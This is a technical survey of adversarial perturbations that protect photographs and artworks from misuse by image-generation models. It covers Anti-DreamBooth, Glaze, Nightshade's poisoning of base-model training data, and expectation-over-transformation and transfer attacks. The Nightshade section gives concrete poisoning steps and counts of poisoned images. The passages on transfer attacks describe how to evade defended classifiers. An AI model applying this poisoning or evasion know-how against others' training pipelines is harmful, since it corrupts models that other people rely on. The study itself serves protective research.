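A perturbation against an image-editing model only has to work on a model whose weights are fixed. When an unauthorised user fine-tunes a model on someone's perturbed pictures, however, the weights change as the model learns from those pictures.

For pictures of a person, most of these experiments fine-tune the model with a method called DreamBooth. The user captions every photograph "a photo of sks person", where "sks" is a rare string that the model has few associations with. A second loss term, added to the denoising loss, trains the model to keep reproducing its own pictures of ordinary people, so that the word "person" does not come to mean only this person.

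### A problem with two levels

Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, write the owner's task as one optimisation inside another:

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_i L\big(\theta^*,\,x_i\big)\qquad\text{where}\qquad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i L_{\text{ft}}\big(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i\big).$$

In the inner problem, the user fine-tunes the model on the perturbed photographs x_i + δ_i with the DreamBooth loss L_ft and gets the weights θ*. In the outer problem, the owner seeks perturbations δ_i that give those weights a high denoising loss L on the clean photographs x_i.

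The perturbation does not appear in the outer loss at all. It acts only through the weights:

$$\frac{dL}{d\delta}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta^*}\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\delta}.$$

To compute the second factor exactly, the owner would have to backpropagate through the user's whole training run, which lasts 1,000 steps in these experiments, and repeat this for every PGD step. The methods below avoid this by either attacking a part of the model that fine-tuning does not change or using a substitute for θ* that takes little compute.

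### Glaze and the frozen encoder

The usual ways of fine-tuning Stable Diffusion change the denoiser, the text encoder or both, but not the image encoder. A perturbation that shifts a painting's latent will therefore shift it in the same way throughout training. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) uses this to protect an artist's style without simulating the fine-tuning. It builds on *Fawkes* (2020), which shifts the features of a person's photographs towards those of another face, so that a recognition system trained on them learns the wrong features for that person.

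Glaze aims each painting at a copy of itself in another style:

1. Compute the average features of the artist's work and of 1,119 candidate styles. Pick a target style T at random from those whose distance from the artist lies between the 50th and 75th percentiles.
2. Redraw each painting x in style T with Stable Diffusion, which gives Ω(x, T).
3. Run 500 optimiser steps to bring the features of the perturbed painting close to those of the redrawn one.

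With Φ for the image encoder, the third step minimises

$$\big\|\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi\big(\Omega(x,T)\big)\big\|_2^2+\alpha\,\max\big(\text{LPIPS}(x,x+\delta)-p,\ 0\big).$$

The second term is zero unless the visible change exceeds the perceptual budget p, and α sets the weight of the penalty on any excess. No separate limit applies to individual pixel values.

The painting and its redrawn copy show the same subject in roughly the same layout, so they differ mostly in style. An optimiser aiming at an unrelated picture would use much of the perturbation budget to move objects around. Shan and colleagues tested such a target by adapting Fawkes to aim at a random work by another artist, with the same encoder and LPIPS budget as Glaze. Artists rated that protection successful 41.0% of the time, compared with more than 90% for Glaze.

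The main experiment used works by four living artists, who each supplied 26 to 34 unpublished pieces, and 195 historical artists, with 30 pieces each. The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 for 3,000 steps on 80% of each artist's pictures, with the artist's name in the captions, and then generated new pictures in that style. Professional artists compared four imitations with four originals and rated how well the protection had worked.

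With a budget of p = 0.05, the share of "successful" or "very successful" ratings rose from 4.6% to 94.3% for the living artists and from 4.2% to 93.3% for the historical ones. Raising the budget to 0.2 added less than three percentage points. In an automatic test using CLIP to classify the imitations by genre, the share of living-artist imitations for which CLIP's top three guesses missed the artist's genre rose from 2.4% to 96.4%.

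Genre is much coarser than personal style, so the human ratings are the better evidence. However, the artists also counted a protection as successful when the imitation was of poor quality. The 94.3% therefore includes both good pictures in the wrong style and pictures too damaged to use.

### Anti-DreamBooth and the changing surrogate

Le and colleagues approximate θ* instead. Their simpler method fine-tunes a surrogate on clean photographs of the person, freezes it, and uses PGD to raise its denoising loss on the photographs that the owner will publish. This surrogate has never learned from a perturbed photograph, but the user's model will learn from almost nothing else. The main method, alternating surrogate and perturbation learning (ASPL), repeats three steps to reduce the mismatch:

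1. Copy the surrogate and fine-tune the copy on a separate set of clean photographs of the same person.
2. Use PGD on the copy to update the perturbations, raising the copy's denoising loss on the photographs to be published.
3. Fine-tune the original surrogate on the newly perturbed photographs, then return to step 1.

Both methods also replace the outer objective. The owner wants a high loss on the clean photograph after training, but the methods raise the loss on the perturbed photograph at the current weights. The second loss can be high while the first is low, because a model can learn to denoise a picture that it initially denoises poorly.

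The experiments used 50 people from each of two face collections, VGGFace2 and CelebA-HQ, with four protected photographs per person. The perturbation budget was 0.05. Le and colleagues do not give the pixel scale, but the average PSNR of the protected photographs corresponds to a typical change of about 5 steps in 255. This suggests that pixel values run from −1 to 1 and that the budget is about 6/255. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on each set of four and generated 30 pictures per prompt. The table gives the results for the training prompt. Identity is the similarity between the generated face and the person's real photographs according to a face-recognition network, measured only where a detector found a face. The last column is an automatic score of face quality.

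| Data set and protection | No face found | Identity | Face quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2, none | 7% | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGGFace2, fixed surrogate | 56% | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| VGGFace2, ASPL | 63% | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| CelebA-HQ, none | 10% | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| CelebA-HQ, fixed surrogate | 34% | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| CelebA-HQ, ASPL | 31% | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Human judgments support the VGGFace2 result. Forty participants looked at sets of six pictures generated by models fine-tuned on clean or ASPL-protected photographs. On average, they judged 4.72 of the six pictures to be of good quality without protection and 0.42 with it. The number they judged to show the right person fell from 3.70 to 1.16.

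The protection was weaker on CelebA-HQ, where two thirds of the pictures still contained a detectable face. The alternation made little difference on either data set and took five minutes instead of two.

The perturbation budget had a larger effect. On VGGFace2, the identity score fell only to 0.58 at a budget of 0.01, but to 0.38 at 0.03 and 0.21 at 0.10. The perturbations also became more visible, with LPIPS rising from 0.01 to 0.12 and then 0.40 across the same budgets. Even at the default budget, LPIPS was 0.21, about four times Glaze's limit.

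Results from a later comparison are more favorable to the alternation. In *Rethinking and Red-Teaming Protective Perturbation in Personalized Diffusion Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied seven protections to photographs of four people from VGGFace2 and fine-tuned models on the protected images with DreamBooth. Both scores range from −1 to 1, and lower scores mean stronger protection.

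| Protection | Surrogate | Identity | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −0.13 | 0.15 |
| PhotoGuard | pretrained model | −0.18 | −0.24 |
| AdvDM | pretrained model | −0.27 | −0.36 |
| Glaze | pretrained model | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| MetaCloak, which also prepares for transformations | fine-tuned | −0.35 | −0.53 |
| Anti-DreamBooth, fixed surrogate | fine-tuned | −0.43 | −0.54 |
| ASPL with several surrogates | fine-tuned | −0.62 | −0.50 |
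| ASPL | fine-tuned | −0.67 | −0.52 |

All four methods that fine-tune a surrogate did more damage than the three that use the pretrained model unchanged, as the two-level formulation would predict. The identity scores are hard to interpret, though, because even the model trained on clean photographs scored below zero, meaning that its portraits barely resembled the people by this measure. Glaze is also at a disadvantage on faces because it is designed for artistic style.

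### The perturbation as a shortcut

Liu and colleagues point out that portraits generated by a model fine-tuned on faintly perturbed photographs are much more distorted than the photographs themselves. The reason is not obvious, because a model that learned its training pictures perfectly would generate a normal face with a faint pattern over it. Random noise of the same strength does not disturb the fine-tuning.

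Liu and colleagues explain this as shortcut learning, in which a model learns an easy pattern that happens to accompany the right answer. The string "sks" has almost no prior meaning, and during fine-tuning it always appears with both the face and the perturbation. They argue that the perturbation's fine-grained pattern is easier to learn than a face, so linking "sks" to the pattern reduces the training loss faster. A prompt containing "sks" then produces an exaggerated version of the pattern.

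As evidence, they ran clean and perturbed portraits through CLIP. The perturbed portraits matched descriptions of a person less closely, and CLIP was more likely to classify them as noise. This shows a mismatch between picture and caption, but it does not establish how the model learns this mismatch, because Stable Diffusion uses only CLIP's text encoder and encodes pictures with a separate one.

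Liu and colleagues tested this more directly by adding "with t@j noisy pattern" to the person's training captions, and "without t@j noisy pattern" to those of ordinary people and to the final prompts. If the model had associated the pattern with "sks", it should now associate it with the new phrase instead, and the portraits did become cleaner. But they also steered generation away from the words "noisy" and "low quality", which could account for some of the gain. The results also depended heavily on the wording, with an identity score of 0.21 for "t@j noisy pattern" and −0.49 for "bhi noisy perturbation". The results fit the shortcut explanation, but this test does not separate it from other possible causes.

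### Changing the fine-tuning method and the base model

An image's owner cannot choose how someone else will train a model on it. *Can Protective Perturbation Safeguard Personal Data from Being Exploited by Stable Diffusion?* (Zhao, Duan and colleagues, 2023) compares training methods on protected faces from CelebA-HQ. Plain fine-tuning has no second loss term to preserve the meaning of "person", and LoRA trains a small set of additions to the attention weights instead of the full network. Textual inversion learns only the vector for a new word. In the other three rows of the table, the text encoder was also trainable. Higher FID means more damage to the generated pictures.

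| Fine-tuning method | Clean | AdvDM | Anti-DreamBooth | Later variant of AdvDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 101.5 | 240.4 | 382.1 | 134.7 |
| LoRA | 119.8 | 424.7 | 439.1 | 100.5 |
| DreamBooth | 95.9 | 380.2 | 408.4 | 174.0 |
| Textual inversion | 136.1 | 411.2 | 500.6 | 294.4 |

Anti-DreamBooth did the most damage in every row, including those for the three fine-tuning methods it does not simulate. The later variant of AdvDM was far less consistent. It more than doubled FID with textual inversion, but with LoRA the result was slightly better than with clean photographs.

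Zhao and colleagues found that protections do less damage when the user trains only the denoiser and leaves the text encoder fixed. Le and colleagues trained both, so their main results come from the case more favourable to the owner. The shortcut account may explain the difference, since a trainable text encoder gives the model a second place to attach the pattern to "sks". Freezing the text encoder also worsens the user's results on clean photographs. With DreamBooth, FID (lower is better) was 148.5 with a fixed text encoder and 95.9 with a trained one.

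Changing the base model had less effect, at least within one family. ASPL lowered the identity score from 0.46 to 0.18 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 0.49 to 0.20 on version 1.5. When Le and colleagues computed the perturbation on version 1.4 and fine-tuned version 2.1 on the perturbed images, the score was 0.31, almost the same as when they used version 2.1 for both steps. Shan and colleagues tested Glaze with image encoders that differed from the imitator's in architecture and, in one case, in training data. Raters still judged the protection successful in more than 90% of their ratings.

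The prompt mattered more on the older versions of Stable Diffusion. After training on protected photographs, version 1.4 produced no detectable face in 80% of pictures for "a photo of sks person", but in only 17% for "a dslr portrait of sks person". On version 2.1, the rates were 63% and 76%, respectively. Results for the training prompt can therefore overstate the protection, since a user can try other prompts.

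A transformer editor needs no fine-tuning, so a perturbation would have to disrupt the editor directly rather than corrupt a fine-tuning run.

### Mixing clean and perturbed images

Most people who start protecting their pictures have already published others. Le and colleagues kept the training set at four photographs per person and replaced perturbed ones with clean ones:

| Perturbed | Clean | No face found | Identity |
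|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 63% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1 | 50% | 0.43 |
| 2 | 2 | 29% | 0.53 |
| 1 | 3 | 8% | 0.61 |
| 0 | 4 | 7% | 0.63 |

They describe the protection as still effective with two clean photographs, which overstates the results somewhat. Full protection lowers the identity score by 0.30. One clean photograph removes a third of that reduction, two remove two thirds, and three remove almost all of it. The shortcut explanation would also predict this, because in a clean photograph "sks" appears with the face but without the pattern. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that both AdvDM and Anti-DreamBooth weaken as the share of protected pictures falls, and that AdvDM does worse than Anti-DreamBooth when the share is small.

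Glaze held up much better when only a quarter of the training pictures were perturbed, with artists still rating the protection successful 87.2% of the time. The figures are not directly comparable, since a slightly wrong style may be useless to an imitator but a slightly wrong face can still be recognisable. Glaze may also benefit from pulling all of an artist's perturbed works towards one other style, so that their effects add up, whereas Anti-DreamBooth changes each photograph in whatever direction raises the loss. A shared target is not enough on its own, though. Le and colleagues also tried versions that pulled every photograph towards one target picture, and these lowered the identity score only from 0.63 to 0.57 at best.

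### Nightshade and the training of base models

One artist's pictures are a tiny minority of the hundreds of millions in a base model's training set. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) therefore aims to corrupt a common concept, such as "dog", for everyone who uses the trained model, rather than to hide a person or a style from one user.

This is feasible because the examples of any one concept are also a small minority. In LAION-Aesthetic, a public training set with 600 million captioned pictures, over 92% of nouns each appear in fewer than 0.04% of the captions. To turn "dog" into "cat", Nightshade proceeds as follows:

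1. From a collection of captioned dog pictures, select the 5,000 captions whose text encodings lie closest to the word "dog", and draw the required number at random.
2. Ask an open model for "a photo of cat" to get a set of typical cat pictures.
3. Perturb the real dog picture that belongs to each caption until its features resemble those of a generated cat, with an LPIPS limit of 0.07.

The loss has the same form as Glaze's, with the generated cat in place of the restyled painting. The poisoned pictures still look like dogs and match their captions, but during training the model receives features close to those of a cat. Because the captions are focused and the generated cats are typical, the poisoned examples push the weights in a similar direction. Ordinary dog pictures vary more, so their effects partly cancel.

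Shan and colleagues attacked 121 objects and art styles. They counted the attack as successful when CLIP assigned a generated picture to any concept other than the requested one, which happened less than 8% of the time with clean models. On Stable Diffusion XL, 100 poisoned pictures gave an 85% success rate, and 200 gave 96%. Attaching dog captions to cat pictures needed about 1,000 examples to pass 90%, and perturbations made with Glaze needed about 800. The damage also spread to neighbouring concepts. With 100 poisoned pictures, the success rate was 76% for the closest terms, such as synonyms, and 5% for unrelated ones. When the perturbations were computed on a different model from the one being trained, the success rate with 200 poisoned pictures was between 72% and 90%.

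The figure of 100 pictures depends on the size of the training run. Shan and colleagues updated an already trained model, Stable Diffusion XL, with 100,000 new pictures. A concept with a frequency of 0.04% would appear in about 40 of those, so the poisoned pictures would outnumber the clean ones. In a model trained from scratch on a million pictures, the number of poisoned pictures needed stayed at about 2% of the number of clean pictures related to the concept. The researchers estimate that the large pretrained models had learned each concept from 986,000 related pictures on average. If the same proportion held, an attacker would need about 20,000 poisoned pictures per concept to corrupt such a model during its initial training.

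In the most dramatic result, poisoning 250 concepts made Stable Diffusion XL fail on unrelated prompts too. Its FID rose from 15.0 to 39.6, compared with 49.4 for a model that outputs random noise. This result needs a similar qualification, because at 100 poisoned pictures per concept, a fifth of the pictures in the update were poisoned (25,000 alongside 100,000 clean ones).

Shan and colleagues present Nightshade as a deterrent that would make it risky for companies to scrape pictures against their owners' wishes. It does not prevent anyone from fine-tuning on a particular artist's work. Even in the small update, attacks needed about 50 pictures to succeed 70% to 80% of the time, and a scraper may collect only some of what an owner publishes. An illustrator with thirty paintings of dragons would probably need other artists to poison the same word, and Shan and colleagues suggest that owners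 coordinate their choice of concepts.

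## Theory: one perturbation for many image transformations

A picture seldom reaches a generator exactly as its owner saved it. Websites shrink and recompress uploads, and users crop them. Most of the attacks above optimise the perturbation for the saved file alone, so PGD has no reason to prefer one that survives these changes. The owner can give it one by putting the changes into the loss. If T is a transformation drawn at random from a chosen distribution 𝒯, and L is any attack loss, the transformation-consistent objective is

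$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{T\sim\mathcal T}\big[L\big(T(x+\delta)\big)\big].$$

### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced this approach for classifiers and called it expectation over transformation (EOT). Earlier perturbations often stopped working when a camera viewed the picture from another angle. To prevent this, they maximised the average log-probability of a chosen wrong label y over many views. They also replaced the fixed budget with a penalty on visible change, measured after the transformation:

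$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{T}\Big[\log P\big(y\mid T(x')\big)-\lambda\,\big\|\mathrm{LAB}(T(x'))-\mathrm{LAB}(T(x))\big\|_2\Big].$$

LAB is a colour space in which distances roughly match perceived differences, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Nobody can compute an average over every possible rotation and crop. But the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so k random transformations give an unbiased estimate. By the chain rule,

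$$\nabla_\delta\,\mathbb{E}_T\big[L(T(x+\delta))\big]\;\approx\;\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}J_{T_i}^{\top}\,\nabla L\big(T_i(x+\delta)\big).$$

J_T is the matrix of derivatives of the transformed pixels with respect to the original ones, and its transpose carries the gradient back to the original picture. For a crop, it puts the gradient back in the region that the crop kept and leaves zeros elsewhere. For a rotation, it turns the gradient back by approximately the same angle. Each step then works as follows:

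1. Draw k transformations and apply each one to the current picture.
2. Compute the loss and its gradient on each transformed copy.
3. Carry the gradients back and average them.
4. Take one PGD step with the average, then draw new transformations.

The estimate's random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, while the computation grows in proportion to k. With ten transformed copies at every step, PhotoGuard's diffusion attack would take over 50 minutes per picture instead of about five. Athalye and colleagues used 40 views per step for three-dimensional objects, but saved rendering time by reusing up to 32 of them in the next step.

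They first perturbed 1,000 flat ImageNet photographs to fool the classifier under rotations of up to 22.5 degrees, rescaling, shifts, noise and brightness changes. Over 1,000 new random transformations of each photograph, the classifier gave the chosen wrong label 96.4% of the time on average. They then applied the method to the surface colours of ten digital objects, with twenty wrong labels for each, and had a success rate of 83.4%. Finally, they 3D-printed a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle. In 100 photographs from different viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle 82 times and a turtle only twice.

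The method gives no guarantee for transformations outside the chosen distribution. Athalye and colleagues also found that a wider distribution generally requires a larger perturbation, and that no perturbation can survive some transformations. For example, replacing every pixel with a random value erases any perturbation.

Checking a finished perturbation takes more samples than a gradient step. Xu and Singh (2022), in *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that

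$$n\ \ge\ \frac{1}{2\psi^2}\ln\frac{2}{\phi}$$

random transformations are enough to estimate how often a perturbation survives, with an error below ψ and a probability of at least 1 − φ. For an error of 5 percentage points and a probability of 95%, n is 738. With 40 samples, the formula guarantees an error below only about 21 points. A classifier can process 738 copies quickly, but testing one protected portrait this thoroughly on an image editor would take 738 edits.

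Xu and Singh studied a perturbation, such as a transparent sticker on a camera lens, that must work on any picture. The transformation therefore acts on the perturbation alone, which gives x + T(δ) instead of T(x + δ). Their method updates the perturbation until its estimated robustness reaches a threshold, and they report up to 23% more robustness than with simpler combinations of EOT and universal perturbations. They also consider an attacker who does not know which transformations to expect. Optimising over random combinations of spatial, colour and frequency changes produced perturbations that held up well under fog effects and JPEG compression, which the optimisation did not include. Image owners face a similar problem because they cannot list everything a website or user might do to an image.

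### Why consistency costs strength

A two-pixel image illustrates the trade-off between a perturbation's strength on the original image and its strength after a transformation. Suppose a linear model scores the image with weights (3, −2), and the only transformation swaps the pixels. If we ignore the swap, the strongest perturbation within the budget is (ε, −ε), which follows the signs of the weights and raises the score by 3ε + 2ε = 5ε. The swap turns it into (−ε, ε), which lowers the score by 5ε.

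The gradient is (3, −2) without the swap and (−2, 3) with it. If both cases are equally likely, EOT averages these to (0.5, 0.5), which gives the perturbation (ε, ε). This raises the score by 3ε − 2ε = ε whether or not the pixels are swapped, which is only a fifth of the original increase. To get back to 5ε, the owner would need five times the budget.

The same reasoning covers any linear score w·x and any set of k linear transformations with matrices A₁ to A_k:

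$$\varepsilon\,\Big\|\frac1k\sum_i A_i^{\top}w\Big\|_1\ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon}{k}\sum_i\big\|A_i^{\top}w\big\|_1 .$$

The left side is the best average shift that one perturbation can produce. The right side is the average shift if the owner could compute a separate perturbation for each transformation. The two are equal only if the gradients, once carried back to the original picture, never have opposite signs. For a deep network, this analysis holds only approximately and near one picture, but it fits the finding that wider distributions of transformations need larger perturbations.

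The perturbation EOT finds also depends on the probability the owner assigns to each transformation. If the swap happens in a quarter of cases, the average gradient is (1.75, −0.75), and the best perturbation is again (ε, −ε). This gives a higher average shift, 2.5ε, but fails whenever the swap happens. In this example, EOT protects both cases only if the probability of a swap is between 40% and 60%. An owner who needs protection against a rare transformation would have to give it more weight or maximise the smallest loss instead of the average.

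### A gradient for JPEG compression

Cropping and resizing have useful derivatives, but JPEG compression does not. It divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and converts each block into coefficients for coarse and fine patterns. It then divides each coefficient by a step size q, which is larger at lower quality settings, and rounds the result to a whole number. Rounding gives the same output over a range of inputs and then jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and backpropagation returns no gradient.

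The straight-through method uses real rounding in the forward pass but treats its derivative as 1 in the backward pass. For a coefficient c, the compressed value is q · round(c/q), and the substitute derivative is q · 1 · (1/q) = 1. The remaining operations are a linear conversion and its inverse, which cancel out, apart from the reduction of colour resolution and the clipping of extreme values. The estimate is therefore simply

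$$\nabla_\delta L\big(\mathrm{JPEG}(x+\delta)\big)\ \approx\ \nabla L(u)\Big|_{u=\mathrm{JPEG}(x+\delta)} .$$

In practice, the owner compresses the current picture, computes the gradient on the compressed copy, and applies it to the uncompressed one.

The estimate gives a direction but ignores the jumps. With a step size of 10, a coefficient of 13 becomes 10 after compression. Raising it by 1 has no effect, because 14 also becomes 10. Raising it by 3 gives 16, which becomes 20, so a change of 3 turns into a change of 10. The straight-through gradient treats both changes as if compression left them unaltered. *Transform-Dependent Adversarial Attacks* (Tan, Cai and Asif, 2024) instead uses a differentiable approximation of JPEG during optimisation. This also produces a usable gradient, but the owner still has to test the result on real JPEG files.

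### How the same averaging came to serve transfer

Researchers who attacked classifiers soon began using transformed copies of images to make perturbations work on other models. They treated poor transfer as overfitting, comparing the perturbation to trained weights and the surrogate model to training data. Image classifiers overfit less when trained with randomly altered pictures, so attacks might too.

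Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, tested this by changing one line of the usual iterative attack. At each step, with probability p, the attack resizes the 299-pixel picture to a random size of up to 329 pixels and pads it with zeros to 330. It then computes the gradient on this copy. With p = 0.5, a budget of 15/255 and Inception-v3 as the surrogate, they got these success rates:

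| Attack | Inception-v3 (surrogate) | Inception-v4 | ResNet-152 | Adversarially trained Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 64.6% | 23.5% | 21.7% | 8.0% |
| Iterative | 99.9% | 14.8% | 8.9% | 3.3% |
| Iterative, diverse inputs | 99.9% | 35.5% | 21.4% | 5.5% |
| Iterative, momentum | 99.9% | 36.6% | 27.5% | 8.9% |
| Iterative, momentum and diverse inputs | 99.9% | 63.9% | 47.9% | 14.3% |

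The iterative attack does better than the one-step attack on the surrogate but worse on every other model, which is consistent with overfitting to the surrogate. Momentum, which adds earlier gradients to the current one, and diverse inputs both improve transfer, and they work best together. Transforming the picture at every step (p = 1) improves transfer further but weakens the attack on the surrogate, because the optimisation never uses the untransformed picture.

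Xie and colleagues say that their method differs from EOT partly because it takes no expectation at each step. This difference is smaller than it sounds, because using one random copy per step is EOT with k = 1, and momentum averages the gradients from successive copies.

#### Translation as a blur of the gradient

Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, wanted to fool defended classifiers, which base their decisions on different parts of a picture from those that ordinary classifiers use. They averaged the loss over shifted copies. With T_ij for a shift of i pixels in one direction and j in the other, w_ij for its weight and J for the classification loss, the gradient is

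$$\nabla_x\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,J(T_{ij}x)=\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,T_{-i,-j}\big(\nabla J(T_{ij}x)\big)\approx\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,T_{-i,-j}\big(\nabla J(x)\big)=W*\nabla J(x).$$

The first equality is the chain rule, which shifts each gradient back by the opposite amount. The approximation assumes that the gradient on a shifted picture is the same as on the original. The result is a weighted average of shifted copies of one gradient, which is equivalent to blurring that gradient by convolving it with a kernel W. With shifts of up to seven pixels in each direction, the approximation reduces the number of gradients computed per step from 225 to one.

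Dong and colleagues supported the assumption by showing that the average loss hardly changes when pictures shift by up to ten pixels. But a stable loss does not imply a stable gradient. If the loss were exactly the same for every shifted picture, differentiating J(T_ij x) = J(x) would give

$$T_{-i,-j}\big(\nabla J(T_{ij}x)\big)=\nabla J(x).$$

Each term in the sum would then equal the original gradient, and the average would involve no blur. Perfect translation invariance makes the gradient move with the picture, whereas the shortcut requires it to stay in place. The blur may help for another reason, perhaps because smoother perturbations depend less on the fine detail of one network's gradient.

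With four surrogates and a budget of 16/255, diverse inputs alone fooled eight defended classifiers 62% of the time on average, and adding the blur raised this to 82%. The gain was much smaller against the defence that uses JPEG compression, where the success rate rose only from 82.5% to 83.4%.

#### Scaled copies and learned combinations

In *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Lin, Song and colleagues averaged the loss over five copies of an image x: x, x/2, x/4, x/8 and x/16. "Scale" here refers to pixel values, so the copies get darker but stay the same size. The researchers had found that classification loss stays nearly constant when pixel values are multiplied by anything from 0.1 to 1.3. The darkest copy, with a factor of 0.0625, falls outside this range. Combined with diverse inputs, translation invariance and a form of momentum that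 computes the gradient one step ahead, the attack fooled adversarially trained classifiers 93.5% of the time on average.

They also gave a reason why such copies help transfer. A transformation T is loss-preserving if it leaves the classifier's loss nearly unchanged. Applying T before a classifier f gives a new function f′(x) = f(T(x)), which classifies about as well as f but has different gradients. They call this model augmentation. Attacking several transformed copies is then similar to attacking several surrogates, without having to train them.

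Yuan, Zhang and Shan (2021), in *Adaptive Image Transformations for Transfer-based Adversarial Attack*, noted that all these methods compute the gradient of J(f(T(x))) and differ only in T. Their system, AITL, chooses T separately for each picture:

1. Attack training pictures with random combinations of transformations and record how often each result fools several other classifiers.
2. Train a network to predict this success rate from the picture and the combination.
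3. For a new picture, adjust the combination by gradient steps until the predicted success rate is as high as possible, and use it in the attack.

AITL raised average success against eleven defences by 15.88% over a combination of earlier methods when using one surrogate, and by 5.87% when using several. AITL had some advantage in this comparison because its predictor had learned from results on additional classifiers.

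#### When transformed copies hurt

These attacks became standard, and later ones often added more transformations. Jiang and Chen (2026) report in *The Scissors Effect* that using transformations can make an attack less successful. They ran the same attack with and without random resizing and padding on two ResNet-50 surrogates, one ordinary and one adversarially trained, and tested the resulting images on four other ImageNet classifiers. The transformation raised average success from 44.0% to 58.6% with the ordinary surrogate but lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% with the adversarially trained one, which still performed better.

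Jiang and Chen explain the effect of the transformed copies as a trade-off between bias and variance. Resizing shifts the gradient away from its original direction, which is a drawback on any surrogate. Averaging over random copies also cancels noise in the gradient, but adversarially trained networks have little of it. Measurements on the surrogates fit this account, though Jiang and Chen call it only a candidate mechanism. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, the effect was at most 1.5 percentage points and the pattern did not hold. The two-pixel example shows the same drawback, since averaging weakens the perturbation on the original picture. This weakening is worthwhile for transfer only if the discarded part of the perturbation would not have worked on other models anyway.

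### Different goals, one formula

The expression f(T(x)) can be read as a known model f receiving an altered picture T(x), in which case averaging over T makes the perturbation more robust. It can also be read as an altered model f(T(·)) receiving the original picture x, and averaging over T then improves transfer.

Robustness and transfer call for different transformations. For robustness, the owner should choose those that users and websites are likely to apply, at realistic strengths, but transformations used for transfer need not be realistic. Lin and colleagues imitated other models by using copies darkened to a sixteenth of the original brightness, which few people would do to a picture before editing it. Xie and colleagues also tried rotation and flipping, but found that resizing with padding transferred best. An owner who left out rotation for that reason would have no protection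 against someone who rotates the picture.

Success at one goal is therefore poor evidence of success at the other. A perturbation may still work on the surrogate after cropping but have no effect on another editor. It may also transfer to that editor but stop working when a website compresses the file.

### Choosing a reference for an image generator

A cropped photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so an attack on a classifier can use the same label for every transformation. An image generator's output, however, changes with its input. If the user crops the source picture to its left half, the edit will show only the left half of the scene, so comparing it with the full edited picture makes no sense.

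Semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel, is an intermediate case. The correct labels move when the image is transformed, but the attacker still knows them. Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, found that transforming adversarial images made them much less effective against segmentation networks if the attack had ignored the transformation, but added little robustness if the attack had accounted for it. EOT can therefore work when the output is a whole map, provided the attacker has the right reference for each transformed copy.

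With a generator G, that reference is less obvious. The following comparison is a derivation from the definitions, not a summary of experiments. An owner who wants to push the output away from a normal edit can maximise either of these:

$$\mathbb{E}_T\big\|G(T(x+\delta))-G(T(x))\big\|^2\qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{E}_T\big\|G(T(x+\delta))-T(G(x))\big\|^2 .$$

The first compares the result with what the user would have got from the same transformation of the clean picture. If both runs use the same random noise, the difference is zero at δ = 0, so anything above zero comes from the perturbation. The second transforms a single clean edit, G(x). This takes less computation, because G(x) is computed only once, while G(T(x)) requires another run of the generator for each new transformation. But it is correct only if the order of editing and transforming doesn't affect the result.

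Many edits do not have this property. One example is an editor that subtracts the average brightness from every pixel, applied to a picture with the values (2, 4, 9) and a crop that keeps the first two pixels. Editing first gives (−3, −1, 4), which is cropped to (−3, −1). Cropping first gives (2, 4), which the editor turns into (−1, 1). The squared distance between the results is 8, even without a perturbation. An attack that maximises the second objective can therefore score well by increasing an existing mismatch. A diffusion model adds another source of mismatch, because its random noise is not cropped along with the image.

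PhotoGuard's encoder attack uses a fixed latent target instead. With E for the encoder, its transformation-consistent version minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_T\big\|E(T(x+\delta))-z_{\text{targ}}\big\|^2 .$$

The plain grey picture behind z_targ suits this version because it stays grey when cropped, resized or blurred. The owner needs to encode it again only if the transformation changes the size of the picture, and therefore of the latent. A target with visible content should undergo the same transformation as the protected picture before encoding. Otherwise, when the user shifts the protected picture, the perturbation would shift with it, but the fixed latent would still encode the target's features in their old positions.

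The next table applies this reasoning to the protections from earlier sections. The middle column gives the reference in each method's basic published loss, and the right column gives the counterpart derived for a transformed picture. For EditShield, the middle column follows Grebe and colleagues' description.

| Method | Published reference | Counterpart after T |
|---|---|---|
| Ruiz and colleagues, Yeh and colleagues and SPIN, pushing away from the clean edit | clean edit G(x), or its latent | G(T(x)), or T(G(x)) as an approximation |
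| Ruiz and colleagues and Yeh and colleagues, preventing the edit | source picture x | T(x) |
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | fixed uninformative latent | the same latent |
| EditShield | latent of the clean picture, E(x) | E(T(x)) |
| Glaze | features of a restyled copy | features of the transformed copy |
| AdvDM and Anti-DreamBooth | random noise added to the latent | no change |
| DeContext and VETO | none, since the loss uses attention weights | no change |

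Without a transformation, G(T(x)) and T(G(x)) are both just G(x), so the published losses in the first row are compatible with either choice.

AdvDM is especially easy to extend because each of its random draws could include a transformation without another run of the denoiser. The estimate would be noisier, so AdvDM might need more steps. An owner can also add robustness separately from the main attack. For instance, Grebe and colleagues combine VETO with BlurGuard, a method that makes existing protections more robust to transformations.

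### Perturbations that act differently after each transformation

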